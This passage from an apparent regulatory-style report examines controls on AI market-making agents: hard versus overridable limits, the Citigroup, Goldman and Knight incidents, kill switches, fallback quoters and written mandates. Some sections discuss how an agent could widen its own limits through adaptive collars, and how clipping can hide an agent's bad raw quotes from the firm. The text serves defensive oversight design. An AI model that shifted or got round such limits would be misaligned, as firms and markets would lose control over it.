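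Soft blocks depend on someone reading the warning. When a quoting agent changes its price, nobody is at the keyboard, so either staff see the warning after the quote has gone out, or software responds to it and the warning no longer works as a check. Firms therefore have to rely almost entirely on hard blocks to prevent bad quotes from such an agent.

ESMA applies the controls to quotes as well as orders because a quote is a binding commitment that others can trade against as soon as the firm sends it. American firms have sometimes treated quotes more leniently. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms' price controls excluded market-maker peg orders, whose prices follow the market automatically.

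Large orders need a check on the total. If a firm caps each order at 10,000 shares and an algorithm cuts a mistaken order for 1 million into slices of 1,000, every slice passes. ESMA therefore expects the limit to apply to both the original order and each slice, with a running total in case a faulty algorithm keeps sending slices after completing the order. A quoting agent has no original order to check, because it sells a unit, posts a new ask and sells another. The nearest equivalent is a cap on how much it may trade over a period.

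### Citigroup, May 2022

The basket order that shook Nordic shares in May 2022 and led to ESMA's work on these controls shows how overridable warnings fail. A human made the original mistake, and no learning agent was involved. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London wanted to sell US$58 million of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for value, and created a basket of 349 stocks worth US$444 billion.

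The screen had a field showing the basket's value, which should have exposed the error. The field's price feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of −1 and showed a value of −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them, mixed in with the soft ones. The most useful soft block, a limit of US$100 million on the whole basket, went off, but without market data it could report only that the basket's value "cannot be found". The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A last window gave the correct total for what remained of the basket, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

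| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | US$444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | US$248bn |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | US$7bn |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | US$163bn |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | US$24.6bn |

The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after it went in, but by then the bank had sold US$1.4 billion of shares. The bank lost US$48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million.

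Most of the basket never reached the market, which supports FMSB's confidence in layers of limits. But the hard blocks at order entry applied to each stock separately, at US$2 billion or 200 million shares. The intended trade averaged about US$170,000 a stock, so the value limit was roughly 12,000 times the average order. Orders just under that limit in all 349 stocks would have totalled nearly US$700 billion. London had no hard block on the basket's total value. The New York desk had had one since May 2013, and by the time of the incident it was set at US$4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. The bank added a block on total value there 11 days after the incident. It also cut the limit for each stock to US$250 million.

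An agent wouldn't type a number into the wrong box, but software can make the same mistake by passing a quantity where another program requires a value. No person would then see the last window.

### Choosing and revising the numbers

ESMA lets each firm set the level of its limits, but expects a documented method that uses quantitative data. The method should account for the type of trading, the asset, its liquidity and volatility, the venue, the firm's risk tolerance, and the full range of signals on which the algorithm might act. A firm can work out that range for a fixed formula, but if the signals come from reinforcement learning or generative AI, it can only estimate the range by running the model. Such a firm is safer if it bases its hard limits on the loss it can bear and its soft limits on the agent's normal behaviour.

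Published figures for price collars are rare, but Matrix Executions, an American broker, gives its own in *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2022). It rejects an order for an option trading at $5 or less if the order's price is worse than the market price by $0.50 or more. The margin is $1 for options between $5 and $100, and 1 per cent from there to $1,000. The collar allows an error of nearly 100 per cent on an option at $0.50, but less than 2 per cent on one at $50. A single percentage for all options would either block ordinary trades in cheap options or let through large errors in expensive ones.

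Because volatility changes, any fixed limit will be wrong some of the time. Suppose a control suspends trading if the mid moves by more than 0.50 within a hundredth of a session. With the volatility of 2 from the worked example, ordinary randomness triggers it in about 1 per cent of such intervals. If volatility doubles, that rises to about 21 per cent, and the desk will ask for a wider limit. Citigroup had a similar control that suspended an order once the stock had moved 5 per cent from its price on arrival. The bank raised the limit to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic unsettled markets, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident in May 2022. The FCA found that a 5 per cent limit would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. For temporary credit limits, FINRA recommends restoring the old values afterwards and testing any software that does so automatically.

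On 20 August 2013, a configuration error in new software at Goldman Sachs turned the firm's internal indications of interest in various options into live orders, all priced at $1 (SEC, 2015). Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. The firm had set much wider price limits for the period before the opening than for the period after it. Limits like the daytime ones would have blocked thousands of the orders.

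Goldman also had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing messages when they came too fast. The breakers worked, but staff lifted several of them repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it, under a policy they did not fully understand, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's account of the case. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The potential loss was US$500 million, but the actual loss was about US$38 million because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. Goldman paid a penalty of US$7 million without admitting or denying the findings. By ESMA's later standard, a breaker that the staff on duty can lift without a review is only a soft block.

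ESMA expects firms to test the controls before use, after a major change to any algorithm that governs them, and after an incident or market change that casts doubt on them. The tests have to follow an order through every system it passes through. Citigroup tested its systems separately, and the PRA thought that testing them together could have exposed the gaps. FINRA's more basic advice includes checking that hard blocks work.

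ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they revise the limits. The counts are hard to interpret on their own. If a collar hasn't triggered in a year, the agent may be quoting well or the collar may be too wide to matter. If it triggers a hundred times a day, it may be too tight, or the agent may be using it as part of its pricing. The firm also needs the total number of quotes, to compare trigger rates, and a record of how close permitted quotes came to the limit, because an agent that always asks 99.51 when the floor is 99.50 never triggers the control.

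A change in the share of an agent's actions that a limit cuts back is more informative than the level. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) tracks this share while a learning agent trains. In normal liquidity it stayed at or below 0.2 per cent. When the researchers shifted the pattern of customer orders, it jumped to 25 per cent while the agent tried aggressive hedging, then fell to zero once the agent had learned to control its inventory through its quotes. A similar jump after a live agent was retrained would give the firm an early sign that something had changed, even though the limit had stopped every bad quote.

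### Errors that pass every limit

A wrong reference price shifts both the quote and the collar. Suppose a faulty feed puts the mid at 90 when the market is at 100. With no inventory, the agent quotes about 89.15 and 90.85. A 5 per cent collar around the same feed permits prices from 85.50 to 94.50, so it passes both quotes and would block a quote at the correct price. The first sale, at about 90.85, loses about 9.15. If the gateway reads the same data as the model, only its code is independent, although FMSB calls the gateway independent because it lies outside the AI layer.

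A second source for the reference price helps, such as the last trade or the previous day's close, and FINRA recommends having a substitute ready. The check should also reject the order when it has no valid price. Citigroup's software replaced a missing price with −1 and continued. Limits stated in units still work when the price is wrong or missing. Each sale also raises the agent's own ask by about 0.40, so with a limit of five units short, the false feed costs the agent about 42 before the selling stops.

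Losses can also build up over many permitted quotes. If the gateway caps the loss on each trade at 10,000, then 500 trades can still lose 5 million. An inventory limit may not help, because an agent that repeatedly buys a unit at 100.90 and sells it at 99.10 loses 1.80 each time but never holds more than one unit. A loss limit eventually stops the agent, and a throttle may stop it sooner. But a throttle is hard to set for a market maker, whose normal business is repeated trading. ESMA lets a firm leave out a control that doesn't suit a strategy if it explains why in its annual self-assessment.

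The same problem arises across agents. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 language-model agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days. *Response to Consultation*, which the system's developer, DXRG, sent to the FSB, reports that 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same asset within an hour. The agents could not message one another, but each could see a market that the others had already moved. A cap on each account would not have prevented the rush. DXRG cautions that results from its small, closed market don't establish what would happen in a large one. Checks on single orders also can't detect spoofing or collusion within the limits.

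The most serious gap arises when the agent can change its own limits, which it can do even without permission to edit them. Suppose the firm sets the collar at 2.5 times the model's estimate of volatility, so that it adapts to the market. With σ at 2, the collar is 5 either side of the mid. When the false feed reports σ as 4, the collar widens to 10 and lets through the ask of 93.45 that a fixed collar would have stopped. ESMA considers it good practice to update controls during the day as conditions change, which is reasonable if the inputs don't come from the agent. Slow recalibration has a similar weakness. If the firm resets the collar every quarter to fit the agent's recent quotes, the collar will follow any drift in those quotes.

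*Beyond Forecasting* keeps the limits on a language model out of its prompt, citing earlier work that found such guidance unreliable. DXRG's tests before launch suggest why. Moving an unchanged statement about fees earlier in the prompt raised the share of cases in which the agent cited it from 3 to 74 per cent. A limit whose effect depends on its position in the prompt is not a hard block. DXRG recommends that the model only propose an action, that fixed software outside it decide whether the exact order may go through, and that the agent never be able to expand its own permissions or disable its monitors.

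Barton and colleagues credit the system's reliability to this layer of software around the model. Their headline figure, that 99.9 per cent of submitted transactions settled, covers only those that had already passed the checks. It shows that settlement worked but does not measure whether the prices were good.

### Clipping the agent's output or training it within the limits

The floor in the worked example clips the agent's output by replacing a forbidden quote with the nearest permitted one. Clipping works with any model, needs no retraining and guarantees that the quote respects the limit. But the agent doesn't adjust the rest of its behaviour to the limit. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026), a paper on control systems in general, points out that such a filter minimises the distance from the agent's choice and ignores long-run performance. In the example, the floor makes inventory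 slower to sell, so the dealer should probably lower its bid too, but the clipped agent leaves it at 97.15.

The paper contrasts this with an agent that, both in training and in use, considers only the permitted actions and picks the one with the highest estimated long-run value. In theory this gives the best pricing rule the limit allows, but the search is difficult in practice when prices can take any value. It is easy when the list of actions is short, as in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, whose agent has six. A version with nine actions in the same paper did worse when the pattern of orders kept switching, so permitting fewer actions doesn't always cost money.

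A firm can instead keep the clip in place while the agent trains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem with this called action aliasing. A floor of 99.50 raises asks of 98.85, 95 and 90 to the same price, so they all earn the same reward. Training then doesn't favor 98.85 over 90, and the agent may learn to output either. The clip also hides this from the firm until somebody loosens or removes the floor.

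They compared two ways of including the clip. It can be part of the environment, so that the agent learns its effects only from the results, or part of the agent's own pricing rule, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the raw output changes the clipped one. Aliasing does more damage in the second case, because beyond the limit a small change in the raw ask doesn't change the clipped ask, and the algorithm gets no signal about which way to move.

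The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. The penalty is then 0.65 times some constant for an ask of 98.85 and 9.50 times the same constant for an ask of 90, so the agent learns to stay near the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable remedies, building the clip into the pricing rule could match or beat treating it as part of the environment. They tested this on control benchmarks, so it remains unclear how large the penalty should be for a market maker. *SPoRt* (2025) instead addresses the mismatch by keeping the policy in training within a set ratio of the corrected version that acts.

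Work on trading agents tends to combine the methods. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) is an agent that executes large orders. The code that turns its network's output into an order caps the shares it may trade at each step, so it trains under the same cap that applies in use. The theory for quoting is less settled. *No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints* (2026) argues that existing methods for learning under constraints don't carry over directly, partly because the agent chooses two linked prices from a continuous range, and partly because aiming for the best strategy that respects the limits on average doesn't ensure that the agent stays safe along the way.

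An agent trained within limits seldom reaches them in conditions like those it trained on. Training guarantees nothing about other conditions, so the firm still needs the hard block at the gateway. Before release, the firm should also run the agent in simulation with the clip switched off, to see that the agent had quoted 90 before the clip changed it to 99.50.

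## Can a kill switch stop an agent in time, and what does stopping cost?

Some faulty quotes pass every limit, so a firm also needs a way to stop the agent that produces them. For this purpose, Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires kill functionality, usually called a kill switch. The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of its trading venues.

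A switch that meets this definition does not undo trades or close positions, and it need not prevent the program from sending a new order a millisecond later. The definition also covers only orders at trading venues, so a currency dealer needs a separate way to cut off the prices it streams directly to clients.

### Where the switch can act

Stopping everything is rarely the best response to a fault in one agent. Article 12 therefore requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent. Without that record, the firm can't quickly identify one agent's quotes. ESMA describes stops as narrow as one algorithm in one instrument, in one market or for one client.

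Brokers can also stop a customer's orders. *Emergency Controls*, a help page from the trading software supplier CQG, lists cancellation by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and the user can choose to cancel only buy or only sell orders. The user must confirm first, which prevents accidental cancellations but takes time.

Exchanges and other venues must have their own kill switches. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires a venue to be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the member's clearing firm or the regulator. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), written for the BrokerTec venue, sets out separate procedures for stops initiated by the customer, the venue, the clearing house or the regulator.

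| Level | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument | The agent's quotes in that asset | Its quotes in everything else |
| One agent | All of that agent's quotes | Other agents, including any that hedge its position |
| A desk | Every agent and trader on the desk | The rest of the firm |
| The firm | All its orders at trading venues | Its open positions, and prices streamed to clients unless the firm cuts them off separately |
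| The broker | Orders sent through that broker | Orders sent by other routes |
| The exchange | The firm's orders at that exchange | Its orders at every other exchange |

A firm should check which orders an exchange's kill switch cancels before relying on it. CME Group's *Kill Switch* cancels a customer's ordinary orders and blocks new ones, but it does not cancel mass quotes, the messages with which a market maker updates many quotes at once. The exchange then accepts only messages that keep the connection open, so a market maker that presses the switch may leave its quotes in the market and be unable to withdraw them. The switch also leaves resting orders in place when a market is closed and in the last 30 seconds before it opens. This is a problem because faults in overnight software often show up just before the opening.

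### From alarm to restart

Before anyone can stop an agent, something has to detect the fault, and a loss limit can miss it. In the earlier example, a faulty feed puts the mid at 90 when the market is at 100, so the agent offers to sell at 90.85. If the firm values its trades with the same feed, each sale appears to make a profit of 0.85 a unit when it actually loses 9.15, and the loss limit does not trigger. Comparing the feed with a second source of prices would reveal the problem immediately.

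The decision to stop then has to come from a person or a rule. RTS 6 requires a written policy on when to use the kill function. Without one, the person monitoring the system has to weigh the certain loss of business from stopping against a possible fault, and will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

The next step is to block new quotes before cancelling old ones. If the firm cancels first, the agent detects the missing quotes and replaces them. The block should be at the gateway, because a faulty program may not respond to a stop instruction. DXRG recommends that firms also be able to revoke an agent's credentials, so that venues reject any further messages from it.

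Some resting quotes may trade before the cancel message reaches the venue, so the firm has to confirm with each venue which quotes are still live and which have traded. A firm that believes it is short five units when it is short seven will hedge the wrong amount. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own logs with the venues' records, in real time if the venues supply the information in real time.

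Stopping an agent leaves its position open. The firm can hold the position, hedge it with a related asset or trade out of it, but the stopped agent can't do any of these. RTS 6 requires alternative arrangements for managing open orders and positions. It also requires the firm to be able to shut the algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, which rules out closing a large position in a few seconds. Stopping all the firm's orders also stops its hedging, so at least one route to the market has to stay open under human control.

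Restarting needs more care with a learning agent than with a fixed formula. The formula quotes correctly once the feed works again, but an agent that kept learning during the fault may have learned that selling at 90.85 is quick and, measured against 90, profitable. Repairing the feed does not undo that learning, so the firm should restart from a version it saved before the fault. DXRG proposes a staged recovery, in which staff reconcile the records, rerun the agent's earlier tests and then explicitly authorise it to trade again.

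Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, firms must also test every year whether their kill switch and monitoring can withstand market stress, using twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A cancellation that works in a quiet market may get stuck in a queue when the agent is flooding the same connection. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including changes to the kill switch's logic.

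### Who watches the agent

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders to venues. The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must the risk management function or an independent control function. Staff in that function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

ESMA interprets independence strictly. It does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it doubts that an IT department has the power to challenge a trader. This matters most in the minutes after an alarm, when a trader whose agent has made money all year has a reason to let it keep running, and an engineer may be reluctant to stop another team's trading.

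RTS 6 requires the monitoring system to issue alerts within five seconds of the event. It sets no fixed deadline for staff, who are usually slower than the software and must respond "in a timely manner". The firm must take remedial action as soon as possible, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary.

For some faults, even five seconds is too long. Other professional traders would probably take an offer of 90.85 immediately in a market at 100, so the agent would reach its limit of five units short before the alert appeared. The position limit would hold the loss to about 42, and the kill switch would only prevent further damage. The switch is more useful when small losses add up slowly. If the agent that loses 1.80 each time it buys and resells a unit does so once a minute, stopping it after ten minutes limits the loss to 18, compared with 864 if nobody notices until the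 end of an eight-hour day.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than US$460 million because it could not stop a faulty program for about 45 minutes. The program was an order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually detailed account of how a firm can fail to stop its software, although the router did not set quotes or learn from data.

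The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router. The function included a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once turned the old function on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped once an order was filled.

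When trading opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. It sent millions of orders in response, and Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight held about US$3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and was short about US$3.15 billion of others.

The firm had warnings from about 8.01 that morning, nearly an hour and a half before the opening, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limits, issued no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff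 could not quickly tell where the large ones had come from.

Knight left the router connected while its engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so more customer orders activated Power Peg. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

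Knight's loss averaged about US$10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, which gives a rough idea of how much a firm can lose while people discuss what to do. At that rate, it would have lost about US$850,000 in the five seconds that RTS 6 now allows for an alert. The actual rate varied because the failed repair increased the flow of orders partway through, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got out of its positions.

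A simple automatic stop would have acted much sooner. The account where the positions built up had a limit of US$2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average pace, the position would have passed that limit in less than a second. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Its price limit allowed orders up to 9.5 per cent from the market's best price, but did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. Knight already had software that automatically stopped trading for some strategies elsewhere in the firm when losses passed a threshold.

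The kill function in Article 12 would not have been enough by itself at Knight, because cancelling unexecuted orders does little while the router keeps sending new ones. Knight needed to block the router's output first.

An earlier incident at Knight did involve automated quotes. In October 2011, after a weekend test of the firm's recovery systems, a market-making desk kept using test data when trading began on Monday and lost nearly US$7.5 million. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after a trade, but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC criticised the firm for habitually fixing only the problem that had just occurred.

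Knight paid a US$12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings about its conduct. This was the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty equaled about 70 seconds of losses at the incident's average rate.

### What a stop costs

Knight's experience suggests that firms should stop early, but stopping has its own costs, the first of which comes from the position the dealer still holds. In the worked example, volatility is 2 a session, so a dealer that stops for a quarter of a session with five units unhedged faces a standard deviation of 5 in their value. If the market is liquid and other dealers bid 99.95, selling all five costs only 0.25 against the mid. In a corporate bond with a best bid of 99.25, selling them costs 3.75, and a dealer forced to sell may not get that price for all five.

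Some market makers have also agreed with a venue to keep quoting. ESMA notes that EU law requires them to have systems and controls that let them fulfil the agreement at all times. A firm should therefore know, before it needs the kill switch, when the agreement excuses it from quoting. A currency dealer without such an agreement still risks losing clients who find no price when they most want to trade.

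False alarms can cost more than the faults. The control from the earlier example suspends trading when the mid moves by more than 0.50 within a hundredth of a session. It would catch the feed's jump from 100 to 90 before the first bad sale and save the dealer 42, but it would also go off about 1.2 times a session in a normal market. If the feed fails once in a hundred sessions, the dealer gets roughly 120 false alarms for each real failure.

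Whether that is tolerable depends on how long each stop lasts. The agent in the Avellaneda-Stoikov simulation earns about 65 a session. If each alarm takes it out of the market for 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, it loses about 6.5 each time, or around 800 over a hundred sessions, to prevent a loss of 42. If each alarm pauses it for 30 seconds, the total cost is about 8. The short pause is worthwhile if software can compare the feed with a second source within the 30 seconds. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone but the dealer, which would justify stopping more readily.

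### When many firms stop together

The crash of 6 May 2010 shows how a precaution that is sensible for each firm can hurt the market. American share prices fell steeply that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the SEC investigated the crash, and their findings are in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

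The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, after a large investor started an automated programme to sell 75,000 contracts without regard to price. Many market makers in individual shares used software that paused trading when prices moved past a threshold. The pauses worked as intended, but many firms paused at about the same time. Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to resume. Some widened their spreads or offered smaller sizes, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand and could keep up with only some of their usual securities.

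Sell orders kept arriving, and in some shares almost the only bids left were stub quotes. A stub quote is a token price far from the market, such as a bid of one cent, that a market maker posts to meet a duty to quote without expecting to trade. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. A duty to quote does little for investors if a bid of one cent satisfies it. CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, called for an end to stub quotes in its response to the report.

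CME's own market recovered after a different kind of pause, in which an automatic control stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. According to CME Group, the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought back buyers and led to the recovery. CME has an interest in that explanation, and one episode can't show whether prices would have recovered without the pause. However, the staffs' account of the timing is consistent with CME's explanation.

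The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together for a short, known time, but when a market maker paused, it removed its own bid while everyone else's sell orders kept coming. The two bond dealers in FMSB's example would do the same if their agents withdrew at the same signal.

### Responses short of a full stop

ESMA expects firms to have a range of responses to an alert, set out in advance and proportionate to the likely disruption. The mildest may affect one algorithm in one instrument, and the most severe is the kill switch. A quoting agent can also reduce risk while continuing to quote, by widening its spreads or reducing its sizes. Alternatively, the firm can switch to a fallback quoter, a much simpler program that keeps a cautious price in the market.

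The table applies these to the worked example, for a dealer with no inventory. It assumes the quotes stay at their opening distance from the mid for a whole session, and it uses the model's formula for how many customers they attract. The fallback quoter takes its mid from a separate feed and quotes 2 on either side of it.

| Response | Quotes in a normal market | Buyers a session | Loss per sale if the agent's feed puts the mid at 90 |
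|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.15 and 100.85 | 39 | 9.15 |
| Each quote 1 further from the mid | 98.15 and 101.85 | 9 | 8.15 |
| Half the usual size | 99.15 and 100.85 | 39 | 4.58 |
| Fallback quoter | 98 and 102 | 7 | None |
| Full stop | None | 0 | None |

Widening spreads does almost nothing about a false price, though it is a sensible response to a turbulent market. The dealer loses more than three-quarters of its customers and still sells at 91.85 when the market is at 100. Smaller sizes halve the loss on each trade, but the agent can lose just as much overall by trading twice as often unless the firm also halves its position limit. Only the fallback quoter and the full stop remove the fault, and the fallback works because it doesn't share the agent's feed.

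The fallback is also better for clients than having no quotes at all, because a fund that has to sell can still do so, though at the poor price of 98. If the fallback has a simple skew, the firm can also keep trading out of its inventory. In practice, the firm might earn less from the fallback than it does in the model, which has no informed traders. The few customers who accept such a wide spread during a disturbance may well have information the firm lacks.

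Fallback software can also be wrong. When Knight's engineers went back to the previous version of the router, they spread the fault to seven more servers. A firm therefore has to test its fallback with current data and current systems, regardless of when it last ran. The fallback should also not learn, because the firm needs it to behave in an emergency as it did in the test.

If the firm has reason to distrust the agent or its data, it should disable the agent and either switch to the fallback or stop quoting. If the agent works but the market is difficult, quoting wider spreads and smaller sizes is usually enough, and it still gives others a price to trade at.

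### Who should pull the switch

Breeden thinks it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does, and the FSB's June draft discusses automated monitoring. FMSB expects supervision to stay with people. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a person can supervise an agent without approving each quote, and people still have to write and check any rule that stops the agent automatically, then decide what happens next. DXRG suggests defining human oversight by what the person can do rather than by whether a person is present.

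It is harder to decide whether to wait for a person before stopping an agent. Knight's senior staff watched the positions grow from the opening, and the router still ran for 45 minutes. In the Citigroup case of 2022, the trader took about 14 minutes to cancel the order. Goldman's automatic breakers worked in 2013, but people lifted them. In all three cases, the people on duty were slower or more lenient than a simple rule would have been. None of the cases involved a learning agent, but people would probably find one no easier to judge quickly, because they have a weaker sense of its normal behavior.

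The crash of 2010 is evidence against automatic stops, since automatic pauses helped drain liquidity from the market. Falling prices triggered those pauses, and every market maker saw the same fall. An automatic stop tied to market prices can therefore take many dealers out of the market at once. At Knight, the useful signals came from inside the firm. Its position was over the limit, and its router was sending out far more orders than it had received. A fault like that is unlikely to occur at many firms on the same morning, so an automatic stop triggered by such signals protects the firm with little harm to the market.

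This suggests using automatic full stops when there are signs that the firm's own system has failed, such as a breached position limit, duplicate orders or a price feed that disagrees with a second source. For large market moves, a short automatic pause or a switch to wider quotes is safer for everyone, with a person deciding whether to withdraw altogether. This division is imperfect because an internal fault could also hit many dealers at once if they rented the same model or bought data from the same supplier.

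The throttle on repeated executions in RTS 6 already combines an automatic stop with a restart by a person, which is a good pattern for a quoting agent. A rule can trigger the stop because a mistaken stop usually loses the firm some business. A mistaken restart can repeat the original loss, so a person who has time to think should decide when to restart.

People also need a manual kill switch, because no list of automatic triggers is complete. It is more likely to be used well if independent risk staff can press it without the trading desk's consent.

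### Halting the whole market

A single firm's kill switch can't deal with a problem that arises from many agents together. Breeden's idea of market-wide guardrails addresses that case and could include a kill switch for the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, though she mentioned this only as something simulations could explore. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* put the idea in its headline, but the Bank has not proposed a design or said who would operate the switch.

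Evidence on existing halts is mixed. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) used Nasdaq order book data to study the pauses that American exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash. It found that pauses tended to break price trends and helped prices reflect information, but that volatility and spreads rose, contrary to the usual idea of a cooling-off period. Having the rule also changed how traders behaved when they expected a pause, which the researchers regard as a protection in itself.

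Brugler and Linton looked across securities and found a different balance of benefit and harm. Suspending a share did not necessarily improve trading in that share, but in falling markets it helped keep poor trading conditions from spreading to others. In rising markets, it had the opposite effect. This supports halts in a crash, but a rule that also applied in rising markets might do harm there.

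A halt at one venue also affects the others. *Catching a falling knife* examined sudden price falls that triggered a circuit breaker on the London Stock Exchange. It reports that in the next five minutes, trading largely stopped on other British venues, and those still open had few orders and wide spreads. Dealers seem to need the main market's price before they will quote elsewhere. A halt on a large exchange may therefore come close to a market-wide halt, even without an order from a central bank.

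An exchange's kill switch would help less in currencies and corporate bonds, where much of the trading takes place directly between dealers and clients. No single exchange can stop a currency dealer's stream of prices. A market-wide switch would have to reach each dealer's gateway. Whoever operated it would need the authority to use it and enough data to tell a faulty model from a justified fall in prices. The switch would also be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to disrupt the market.

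Under the British rules on disorderly trading, a regulator can ask a venue to suspend one member's access instead of halting the whole market. If a single firm's agent is at fault and the regulator can identify it, suspending that firm lets everyone else keep trading. The case for a wider halt is strongest when no single agent is faulty and the trouble comes from many of them responding in the same way. But the halt would only delay the problem unless owners changed how their agents quote before switching them back on.

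## What must be written down about an agent's authority, and when does a change need new approval?

A mandate is a written record of what a quoting agent may decide, within what limits, and who answers for it. The firm also uses it to settle who may restart the agent after a stop, raise its position limit or let it quote a new bond. Much of the mandate's content follows from RTS 6, which, in ESMA's summary, requires a firm to have clear lines of accountability, effective internal communication, and separation between its trading desks and the functions that support them.

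You can't tell from a learning agent's code what it will quote next month, so the firm has to write down separately what it intends to let the agent do.

### What a mandate contains

A mandate starts with the agent's purpose, which gives staff something to judge its behaviour against. If the purpose is to earn the spread, an agent that makes most of its money by guessing tomorrow's price is not serving that purpose, even if it never breaches a limit. The firm then lists the permitted instruments and venues, the data the agent may use, and the variables it may set, with a range for each variable. Anything not listed is forbidden. This is safer than listing prohibitions, because an agent that learns by trial and error may find something that nobody thought to prohibit.

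The decisions that stay with people usually include the agent's limits, its risk tolerance, its use in new markets and its return to trading after a stop.

The firm also has to name the people responsible for the agent, starting with the code owner and the business owner that FMSB proposes. FMSB adds that accountable people need performance measures, alerts and ways to intervene. An owner who can't see the agent's position, or can't stop it, can't supervise it. The mandate should also state who may run the agent day to day, whom they must call when something looks wrong, and the conditions under which the agent stops.

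The right scope for a single mandate is less obvious. ESMA warns that a firm can lump many instruments and venues into one strategy, or claim to have thousands of strategies. It defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour. For an agent that quotes 200 bonds, one mandate with a schedule that sets limits for each bond seems sensible. People are unlikely to read 200 separate mandates, and a single limit for every bond would be too loose for some and too tight for others.

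### A mandate for the worked example

The following mandate is for the Avellaneda-Stoikov agent of the worked example, quoting an asset X that trades near 100.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Quote prices to buy and sell X throughout the session, and earn the spread without building up a large position |
| Instruments and venues | X only, on one named exchange |
| Inputs | Main price feed, second feed for checking, the firm's own position, recent trades for estimating volatility |
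| Variables the agent may set | Bid and ask prices, for one unit each, using the approved formula |
| Ranges | Spread from 1.20 to 3.00; centre of the quotes within 2 of the mid; ask at most 0.50 below the mid and bid at most 0.50 above it; inventory from five units short to five long |
| Decisions reserved for people | Risk aversion (γ, now 0.1); k (now 1.5); all ranges; new instruments or inputs; restart after a stop |
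| Code owner | Named head of pricing software |
| Business owner | Named head of the trading desk |
| Approved operators | Two named traders, who may pause the agent but not alter it |
| Escalation | Alerts go to the operator on duty and to independent risk staff, and either may stop the agent |
| Stop conditions | Feeds more than 0.50 apart; inventory beyond five units; a loss of 20 in a session; estimated volatility below 1 or above 3 |
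| Version and expiry | Version 1.0, with the date of approval; lapses after 12 months |

The ranges leave the agent room to adjust its spread. With no inventory, the formula's spread is 1.69 at the opening and narrows to 1.29 by the close. If volatility rose from 2 to 3, the opening spread would be 2.19. The loss limit is further from normal trading. Ending a session with a loss of 20 would be about 13 standard deviations below the average result in the simulation, so the firm can treat it as a fault rather than bad luck.

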